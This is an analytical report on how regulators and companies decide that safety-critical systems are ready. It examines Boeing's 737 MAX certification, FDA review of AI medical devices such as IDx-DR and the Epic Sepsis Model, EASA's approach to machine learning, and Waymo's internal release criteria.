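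In March 2016, the program's two senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. The aircraft did not yet meet the FAA's requirements for behavior near a stall at low speed, so engineers raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Safety engineers normally repeat their hazard analysis when a design changes, but Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures.

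Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the managers who approved the change. He told the committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, although none formally reported to him.

Some employees raised the right questions. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative again raised concerns about faulty readings, but colleagues discounted those concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, although a pilot who fought the system could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both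 crashes.

### What the regulator was told

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing had mentioned it in its 2012 list of changes, but only briefly and in a way that drew little attention. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasized a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan, and the House committee found no evidence that he told the FAA about it.

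Hours after Boeing approved the more powerful version of MCAS in 2016, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove the system from the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated its approval of the redesign with the request to the FAA.

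At least four authorized representatives knew about the ten-second reaction, and the committee found no sign that any of them reported it. Boeing said it was not required to share the documents that recorded it. The committee accepted that not every such failure to report broke FAA rules. It also blamed the FAA, whose offices communicated poorly with one another and asked too few questions.

Boeing later admitted, in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

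The first aircraft to crash, operated by Indonesia's Lion Air, had a sensor replaced the day before. On the next flight, the new sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The following day, MCAS activated more than 20 times before a different crew lost control. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, it activated four times in about six minutes.

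In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. Certification requires a catastrophic failure to be so improbable that engineers do not expect it even once in the life of the fleet. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

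### Did competition with Airbus weaken the checks?

Competition influenced what Boeing built. In December 2010, its main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, which Airbus said would be up to 15 percent more fuel-efficient. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he did not expect the company to put new engines on the 737 and that it would probably build a new small aircraft instead.

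That spring, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by the committee, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and committed to 100 of the re-engined 737s that Boeing was now offering. One analyst estimated that fitting the 737 with new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for designing a new aircraft.

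Changing the product gave Boeing a strong reason to keep the MAX similar to its predecessor, though it did not in itself lower any safety standard. If the two were similar enough, airlines could move their pilots to the new aircraft without expensive simulator sessions. Teal called this level of training a "design objective". A contract signed in December 2011 required Boeing to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

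Boeing's goal of avoiding a simulator training requirement affected engineering decisions. In 2013, management rejected a backup airspeed indicator partly because it might have led to such a requirement. In March 2017, the chief technical pilot wrote about a simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen", and he later persuaded at least one airline not to use simulator training.

We can conclude that competition weakened a readiness decision only if an existing criterion or step was changed and records link the change to a rival or a deadline. The comparison below applies this test to the main decisions on the MAX.

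| Decision | Existing criterion or step | What Boeing or the FAA did | Reason in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew alerting | A current rule on alerts | The FAA granted an exception | Expense, impracticality and pilot training |
| Description of MCAS | Closer scrutiny of new functions | Boeing presented it as part of an older system | Cost, certification and training |
| Pilot training | An FAA evaluation of differences between models | The FAA approved computer training without simulators | Boeing's design objective, backed by the Southwest contract |
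| MCAS redesign | Fresh analysis after a design change | Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis | None in the committee's findings |
| Sensor disagreement alert | A working alert in the approved design | Boeing delivered aircraft without one and put off the fix until 2020 | Timing the fix with the launch of a later model |

The alert in the last row should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It was inoperative on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing blamed its software supplier, although its own tests had missed the problem in 2015.

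The evidence of commercial pressure is strong for the first three decisions. Boeing's own records give cost or training as a reason, and the Southwest contract put a price on the result. None of the records quoted in the committee's findings on these decisions mentions Airbus, so the link to a rival is an inference. It is well supported, because Airbus's new aircraft led Boeing to modify the 737, and Boeing then sold the modified plane to airlines partly on its similarity to the old model. A mention of the A320neo in the 2013 minutes would have met the third condition more directly.

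The case for commercial motives is weaker for the decisions closest to the crashes. The committee's findings cite no record that Boeing chose a single sensor, or skipped the second failure analysis, to save time or money. The records do show pressure on the program as a whole: managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of avionics testing to lower costs. But this general pressure does not explain either decision. Commercial motives may still have contributed indirectly, since a regulator who saw MCAS as a major new function would have had more reason to ask about its sensor.

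### Technical failure, regulatory failure, or both?

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. In a draft report in early 2019, the FAA reviewed several of the problems with MCAS and classed none as a breach. The committee replied that if two planes of a compliant model could crash in less than five months, the regulatory system was at fault. In May 2019, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, conceded to the committee that MCAS should have been designated as safety-critical.

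Boeing defended its training decisions even after the Lion Air crash. In January 2019, it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid and that the system did not affect flight safety. The program's former general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, called the countdown clock an "excitement generator", though he agreed that it also reminded staff of the schedule.

Others blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that its mechanic supplied as proof of the sensor repair. But the captains in both crashes had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The crew on the previous day's Lion Air flight recovered from the failure with help from a third pilot, but pilots could not recover reliably enough to justify an analysis that treated their response as certain.

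Bloomfield and Rushby see the failure as a technical one in the hazard analysis. On this view, better software testing would not have helped, because MCAS was doing what its designers had specified.

An earlier aircraft supports the regulatory explanation. In January 2013, regulators grounded Boeing's 787 after battery fires. The National Transportation Safety Board found that FAA oversight was inadequate, that authorized representatives had missed critical deficiencies, and that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions. The 787 was a new design, not a modified 737 or a response to the A320neo, so competition with Airbus did not create the weaknesses it shared with the MAX. That competition probably made them more dangerous on the MAX by giving Boeing a reason not to draw attention to MCAS.

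### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA. It also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it prohibits managers from interfering with those employees' work.

As the act instructed, the FAA's 2024 guidance emphasizes that manufacturers must document failures and how long pilots take to respond. A manufacturer that relies on the crew's response should check that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognize it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. In complex situations, this may require simulator or flight tests. If pilots cannot do what the analysis assumes, the manufacturer must change the task or the system. These checks address the assumption about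 pilots' responses that failed on the MAX, though the FAA still does not put a probability on crew error.

Congress later relaxed one of its own requirements. The act barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, so Boeing asked for relief. Congress exempted them on condition that the company add other safety features across the MAX fleet. Lawmakers openly changed the requirement because of the deadline, which makes this a documented case of deadline pressure. It does not prove that the aircraft became less safe, because the added features may have offset some of the risk.

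The act also required an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA appointed a panel in January 2023, according to the agency's page *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted all 53 in its response to the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

Boeing never lost its delegated authority entirely. The FAA stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. It renewed Boeing's wider authorization in 2022, but for three years instead of the usual five, to make sure the company made required improvements, as Reuters reported in *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the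 FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

The agency renewed the authorization for another three years from June 2025. That September, the FAA (2025) began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency. Over eight months, the two reached similar findings about production quality, and the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all aircraft of both types from July 20, 2026. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the monthly production limit had by then risen to 47.

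Alternating weeks was a sensible test because it compared Boeing's inspectors with the government's on the same production lines. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and they might be less strict once the comparison ended. The test also covered only whether each aircraft was built to its approved design. The aircraft that crashed had a flaw in that design, so the two groups' similar findings on the factory floor are weak evidence of how Boeing's representatives would now handle a disputed severity class.

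Meanwhile, the FAA is delegating more in other areas. In November 2025, the National Business Aviation Association reported that revised rules let authorized companies take on some certification of pilots and other aviation personnel (NBAA, 2025).

### Machine learning under European rules

Under DO-178C, developers trace code back to written requirements, but they cannot do this for the learned parts of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed a supplementary approach, "learning assurance", which it set out in a 2024 concept paper. Developers define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and test whether the trained model performs well on data not used in training. They then check that the version installed in the aircraft still behaves like the one they trained.

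EASA also distinguishes systems by how much they leave to people. The 2024 paper covers software that assists a human or works alongside one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It excludes models that keep learning in service, so the model in use is the one the developers tested. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

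## How do medical regulators approve AI devices?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold in the United States, authorized its first AI device in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the agency's public list of such devices after an update on September 4, 2026, about three quarters of them for radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 80 authorizations in 2019 and 335 in 2025. As of June 2026, none of the devices appeared to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

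### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A device's class and whether a similar device is already on sale determine which review route the manufacturer takes and how much evidence it must provide.

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices authorized by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Usually moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that device in intended use, technology and performance | 877 |
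| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | Reasonable assurance that the new type of device is safe and effective | 22 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective | 4 |

The counts come from a study of 903 devices reported by RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory professionals. The figure for premarket approval is the total minus the other two counts. About 97 percent of the devices went through 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is about as safe and effective as an older one, called the predicate. Manufacturers can often do this without a new clinical trial.

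The FDA can accept a predicate that works quite differently from the new device. In April 2026, it cleared an alarm made by Bayesian Health for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days (FDA, 2026). The predicate was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which was authorized through De Novo. ImmunoScore makes a single prediction, from up to 22 inputs, for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's software uses 115 inputs and monitors adult patients continuously throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA accepted that both products have the same intended use, which is to help staff judge a patient's risk of sepsis within 24 hours.

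Screening a whole hospital is harder than assessing patients who already look ill, because most of the people screened don't have the disease. The FDA's file included test results for this new setting. According to the summary by Innolitics (2026), a regulatory consultancy, the software flagged 79.4 percent of hospital visits with sepsis and did not flag 89.5 percent of those without it, but only 11.7 percent of the flagged visits involved sepsis. The 510(k) route can therefore involve performance testing as well as a comparison on paper. Its weakness is that each newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, so after several steps a product may have little in common with the one tested in the original trial.

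Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers apply to notified bodies rather than a central regulator like the FDA. These are organizations, usually private companies, that national governments designate to assess devices. A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, reviews its technical and clinical evidence, and issues the certificate it needs to sell across the EU. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can certify themselves, but most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into a higher class. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, which gives it a commercial reason to be accommodating. To limit this, the regulation forbids applying to two bodies at once and requires manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals. American manufacturers also pay fees to the FDA, but they cannot choose a different regulator. Outsiders also have less information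 about AI devices in Europe, where MyBusinessFuture found no public list and cited an estimate of at least 219 on the market in January 2025.

### A trial with the pass mark fixed in advance

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The company IDx built a test, IDx-DR, that staff in an ordinary doctor's office could run. It photographs the retina and reports within seconds whether the patient has more than mild disease. No specialist reviews the photographs to catch the software's mistakes.

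*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company tested it. In 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes who were not known to have the eye disease. The practices' own staff, who had never photographed an eye before, operated the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then used better equipment to take wider, more detailed images of the same patients' eyes. Three expert readers at an independent center in Wisconsin graded those images by majority vote, without seeing the software's answers.

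IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff founded the company, so the safeguards against a biased result matter. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began, held the images and results, and denied the company access to them until the data were final. The researchers fixed the statistical plan in advance and did not look at interim results.

The researchers had also set the criteria for success, after discussing them with the FDA. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. They also set higher targets, which they call superiority endpoints.

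| Measure | Level to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The trial succeeded on both measures. Estimated sensitivity was 87.2 percent, above the target of 85, but the confidence interval extended down to 81.8. The trial therefore gave strong evidence that the test detects more than 75 percent of cases and only modest evidence that it detects more than 85 percent.

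The software detected 173 of 198 people with the disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 without it. It detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form. These figures leave out 73 people who completed the trial. Forty lacked a complete expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about every one, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent, still high enough to pass. The software could not get usable images from the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower sensitivity to about 83 percent.

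A nearly identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory dataset, so a developer relying on that figure would have expected the test to miss 3 percent of cases, but it missed about 13 percent in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop partly to novice photographers and partly to a stricter reference standard, since the Wisconsin readers could see more of the eye than the software could.

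Missing one case in eight would be unacceptable in an aircraft system, but patients screened by this device would often get no examination otherwise. Eye specialists did worse in three earlier studies that used the same grading standard, detecting an average of 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases when they examined the retina directly. Because the acceptable error rate is so high, a trial with 900 people can measure it directly.

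The FDA authorized IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, in April 2018. It was the first time the agency had allowed an AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. The device went through the De Novo pathway, according to the copy of the FDA's decision held by Innolitics. The FDA limited the device's operating domain to the people the trial had covered, adults of 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial did not measure whether patients who got a positive result went on to see a specialist, or whether fewer of them lost their sight. It also wasn't designed to cover other eye diseases. The software gave a clear result to 6 of 11 people with a feature that can indicate glaucoma, so patients with a clear result still need ordinary eye care.

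### A model that hospitals adopted without a review

The Epic Sepsis Model reached far more hospitals with much less scrutiny. Epic Systems, whose software was used by more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. It calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from the patient's electronic record and alerts staff when the score is high. MedTech Dive noted that hospitals were using sepsis tools that the FDA had not reviewed, so each hospital had to decide for itself whether a tool was ready to use.

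Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

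In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The area under the curve was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent. It still sent alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already begun treating many of those who did. Alerts are most useful for patients with sepsis who have not received antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 of them, 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

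Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model was trained to predict when doctors would notice sepsis. Singh's team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a doctor had acted. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what to measure. Epic's software met its specification, but that specification was wrong for a hospital that wanted to catch cases its doctors were missing, and more data of the same kind would not have corrected it.

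The Michigan study covered only one hospital, but later validations elsewhere also found that the model performed poorly. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the first version at every site. The alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases varied from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, and at those thresholds between 13 and 26 percent of alerts were correct. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore catch a very different share of its sepsis cases.

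Even the 60 percent figure overstates the model's performance a little. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 percent of cases in Michigan, so the model would have caught about 42 percent of all cases there.

Sepsis is harder to detect than eye disease because it develops over hours and can't be diagnosed from a photograph. FDA review would not have eliminated the false alarms, since most alerts from Bayesian's cleared device are also wrong. But a review modeled on the IDx-DR trial would have forced someone to define sepsis and set an acceptable miss rate before Epic's model was first sold, rather than leaving that debate to begin three years after its release.

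An even better test would be whether fewer patients die. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a 2022 study of Bayesian's system at five hospitals, in which patients with sepsis were 18 percent less likely to die if clinicians acted on the alert. The result is encouraging, but clinicians who respond promptly to alerts may also give better care in other ways.

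### Permission to change a device later

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, so a manufacturer that retrains its software may need a new submission for every significant update. To address this, the agency proposed the "predetermined change control plan" in 2019. Congress gave it a legal basis in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, which added section 515C to the main statute on devices. Once the FDA has approved a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission, provided that the device remains safe and effective. The section applies to devices with or without AI.

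*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, explains that a plan has three parts. The maker of an eye test might use such a plan to add support for a second camera model.

- The *description of modifications* names the new camera and specifies how the changed device must perform.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will develop and test the change, including the data, the methods and the results it must achieve.
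- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests deal with the risks.

When the new version is ready, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the work followed the protocol and met its criteria. If so, it can release the version and record what it did. If the new camera falls short of the required sensitivity, the maker can't release the version under the plan and must follow the ordinary rules.

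A competitor that cites the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan. Otherwise, a device with updates that no regulator had examined could become the benchmark for new devices.

The FDA's current guidance, issued in August 2025 under the same title, covers AI devices on all three routes. It is not binding, and manufacturers can still submit each change separately. Most seem either to prefer this or to make few changes that need submitting. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found approved plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. They call this a possible missed opportunity but could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Timing may be part of the explanation, since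 the FDA approved the first of these plans only in the third quarter of 2023. A plan also requires the developer to know in advance what it will want to change, which is hard in a young field and would be harder for a general-purpose AI model.

Dabek and colleagues found a publicly reported testing protocol for only 83 percent of the plans, and all four elements they looked for in 72 percent. The protocol replaces a new review, so if it is missing from the public record, doctors and hospitals cannot tell what tests an updated device had to pass.

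### Recalls, and what they say about commercial pressure

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 authorized AI devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall can be a software correction that leaves the product on the market. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and most of the recalled devices had reached the market without reported clinical validation. Publicly traded companies made a little over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls.

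Lee and colleagues suggested that investors' pressure for faster launches might explain the last finding, but other explanations also fit the data. Large public companies probably sell more units to more hospitals, so their faults have more chances to appear. They may also have more staff handling complaints and reporting problems. Since there were about three recalls per recalled device, a few companies with long product lines could account for much of the difference.

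The study also doesn't show that any company dropped a requirement. A manufacturer that launched without a clinical trial had usually done what the 510(k) route allowed. Showing that competition weakened these decisions would require records of a company canceling or shortening a planned trial because of a rival or a launch date. The early recalls are more useful as evidence about the FDA's criteria, because they suggest that clearance without clinical testing lets through faults that ordinary use exposes within months.

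Congress has since asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after deployment. The Congressional Research Service found that some groups are calling for new powers while others are satisfied with the existing ones.

### What the FDA stopped reviewing in 2026

Some medical software doesn't have to go through any of the three routes, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain "clinical decision support" from the legal definition of a device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must not analyze medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information and offer recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them rather than rely primarily on the software.

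In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted this exclusion narrowly. It classified software as a device if the software gave a single answer instead of a list of options or produced a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026. Software that gives one recommendation is still legally a device, but the FDA will not enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exclusion's other conditions.

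FDA's March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, gave examples of software that does and does not need FDA review. A program may predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test without review. If it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it needs review, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check its reasoning. A program may also suggest a diagnosis without review if it uses a radiologist's written findings, but not if it uses the image itself. By the same logic, an alarm that predicts sepsis over the next 24 hours remains a regulated device, so the change does not exempt products like Epic's.

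The agency loosened other rules the same week. It now allows wearables to estimate blood pressure without review if they are sold purely for wellness, although it had earlier sent the company WHOOP a warning letter over such a feature. It also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports.

One reasonable argument for the change to decision support is that when only one treatment is appropriate, a rule that favors lists of treatments encourages developers to add worse ones. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls the new policy a "meaningful clarification" and gives the example of software that recommends a specific approved drug. FDA commissioner Martin Makary said the agency had to "adapt with the times" and presented the revisions as a way to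 promote innovation and investment, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider unusual for changes of this size. The two lawyers agree that the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores without proper validation could endanger patients. They also point out that the FDA rules out a 24-hour prediction without saying how long a period would be acceptable. In practice, the developer will be the first to judge whether its software qualifies, including whether only one option is appropriate.

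The exemption relies on the doctor to catch errors, much as Boeing's hazard analysis relied on the pilot. The FDA recognizes "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, and treats it as a reason to keep urgent uses under review. Even with time to think, a doctor can look at the blood pressure and smoking history behind a score, find them sensible, and still have no way of knowing that the score misses two thirds of cases. Only a study of many patients can reveal that, and the FDA will no longer check that the developer has done one.

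In this documented case, the FDA loosened a criterion for openly commercial reasons. Makary did not mention a rival or a deadline in his stated aims, so the case does not show that a race caused the change. The FDA chose not to enforce the rules rather than declare the software exempt, so it can reverse course without new legislation. Removing software that hospitals already use may take longer. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still running the first version of Epic's model.

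## How do self-driving car companies decide to remove the driver?

In the United States, the company that builds a driverless car also judges whether it drives well enough. Since 1966, federal law has relied on manufacturers to certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, but no federal standard covers how well software must drive. If a vehicle on the road proves dangerous, the agency can investigate and order a recall. In three recall filings from 2025 and 2026, Waymo reported a defect and left the field for a violated standard blank.

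States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and California requires more than most. Few companies get through its three permit stages. According to a California State Assembly count, 36 companies held a permit to test with a safety driver, down from a high of 58, and six had received a permit to test without a driver. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, had lost both its driverless permits.

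The rules California adopted in April 2026 extend these stages to heavy trucks, which must complete 500,000 test miles in each phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules also give the state more control over cars already in service. Emergency officials can close an area electronically, and a fleet has two minutes to leave or avoid it (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The state may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars stay.

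Britain and the countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations require approval before deployment. Under the UN system, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other participating countries accept that approval. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver stays ready to take over. UN regulators have since drafted a broader regulation for cars without a driver, which would add requirements for a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

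Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorization for any car that drives itself. The car must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In 2025, the government said it would bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027 and allow pilot passenger services before then. Waymo has been preparing to operate in London, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. British officials will still depend heavily on data from the company, so its internal decision matters under either system.

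### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo reviews each new configuration of its system before putting it into service. A configuration is a particular combination of hardware, software, vehicle and use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and seven colleagues at Waymo, sets out the twelve criteria the company applies.

| Criterion | What reviewers examine | What they require |
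|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards in the equipment, the driving and the running of the service, including foreseeable misuse | Finished analyses, and safeguards for every cause above a risk target |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how bad the result would be | Analysis and treatment of every substantial risk |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements | A passed test for each requirement, or tracking of the risk if it is above "very low" |
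| 4. Collision avoidance | Responses to conflicts that other road users start | A minimum score against a reference driver in each group of scenarios |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity | A good comparison with human drivers and earlier releases |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Rates that compare well with set targets |
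| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Minimum test scores, and target rates for the most important rules |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | A qualitative judgment that performance matches the targets |
| 9. High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones | Enough coverage, and proficient driving in the key situations |
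| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Bugs found on the road or in simulation, rated by their worst plausible outcome | A decision on every bug in scope |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behavior | Review and approval of each risk above "very low", and resolution on time |
| 12. Field safety | New problems in service | Constant monitoring, with the power to suspend all or part of the service |

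Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, and others measure whether engineers have finished their required work. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. The sixth criterion covers cars that stop and block the way, the problem that worried San Diego's transit agency.

No company can drive hundreds of millions of miles on every new version of its software, so Waymo's fifth criterion uses a predicted collision rate. Engineers estimate the rate before launch from actual crashes, simulations of how recorded events could have ended, and data from earlier releases that behave similarly. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the simulator and on how closely the new software resembles the old.

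Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each review. Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets because, they say, industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. They also give no fixed rule for combining the twelve results. They think such different risks can't yet be added up in a single number, so reviewers make what the paper calls a "qualitative aggregation". No criterion outranks the others, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked a deployment in the past.

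The eye test IDx-DR had to meet two thresholds to pass. Waymo's reviewers, by contrast, can excuse a weak result if the others look good. This flexibility is reasonable when some of the measures are new and noisy, but it makes the outcome depend more on the reviewers' judgment and less on the criteria.

### Who approves a release

At Waymo, each evaluation method has an owner, a technical specialist who proposes targets and writes a report on the release under review. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides on the release. It also approves the targets beforehand, with or without the committee's changes.

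The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can exclude a difficult condition such as dense fog from the operating domain, spread the rollout over a longer period, cap the total mileage, or allot fewer miles to a city with less predictable weather. A doubtful result can therefore lead to a smaller launch rather than a refusal, which is a sensible use of staged deployment as long as somebody is still willing to refuse.

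Favarò and colleagues don't describe a procedure for handling disagreements, such as when an owner thinks a release is unsafe but the committee wants to recommend it. Senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, and each owner presents findings in person. Any risk that stays above "very low" after safeguards becomes an "escalated issue", which somebody must review and approve. These arrangements make it harder for a warning to get lost, as the one about the ten-second pilot reaction did at Boeing, but they don't give the specialist a veto.

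The board is not an independent assessor. Staff from the product and operations divisions take part at every level, alongside safety, engineering and legal staff. Waymo assigns its safety case to certified experts who did not develop the methods they describe, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. The experts and the reviewer can test the reasoning behind a decision, but they work for Waymo, which wants to launch.

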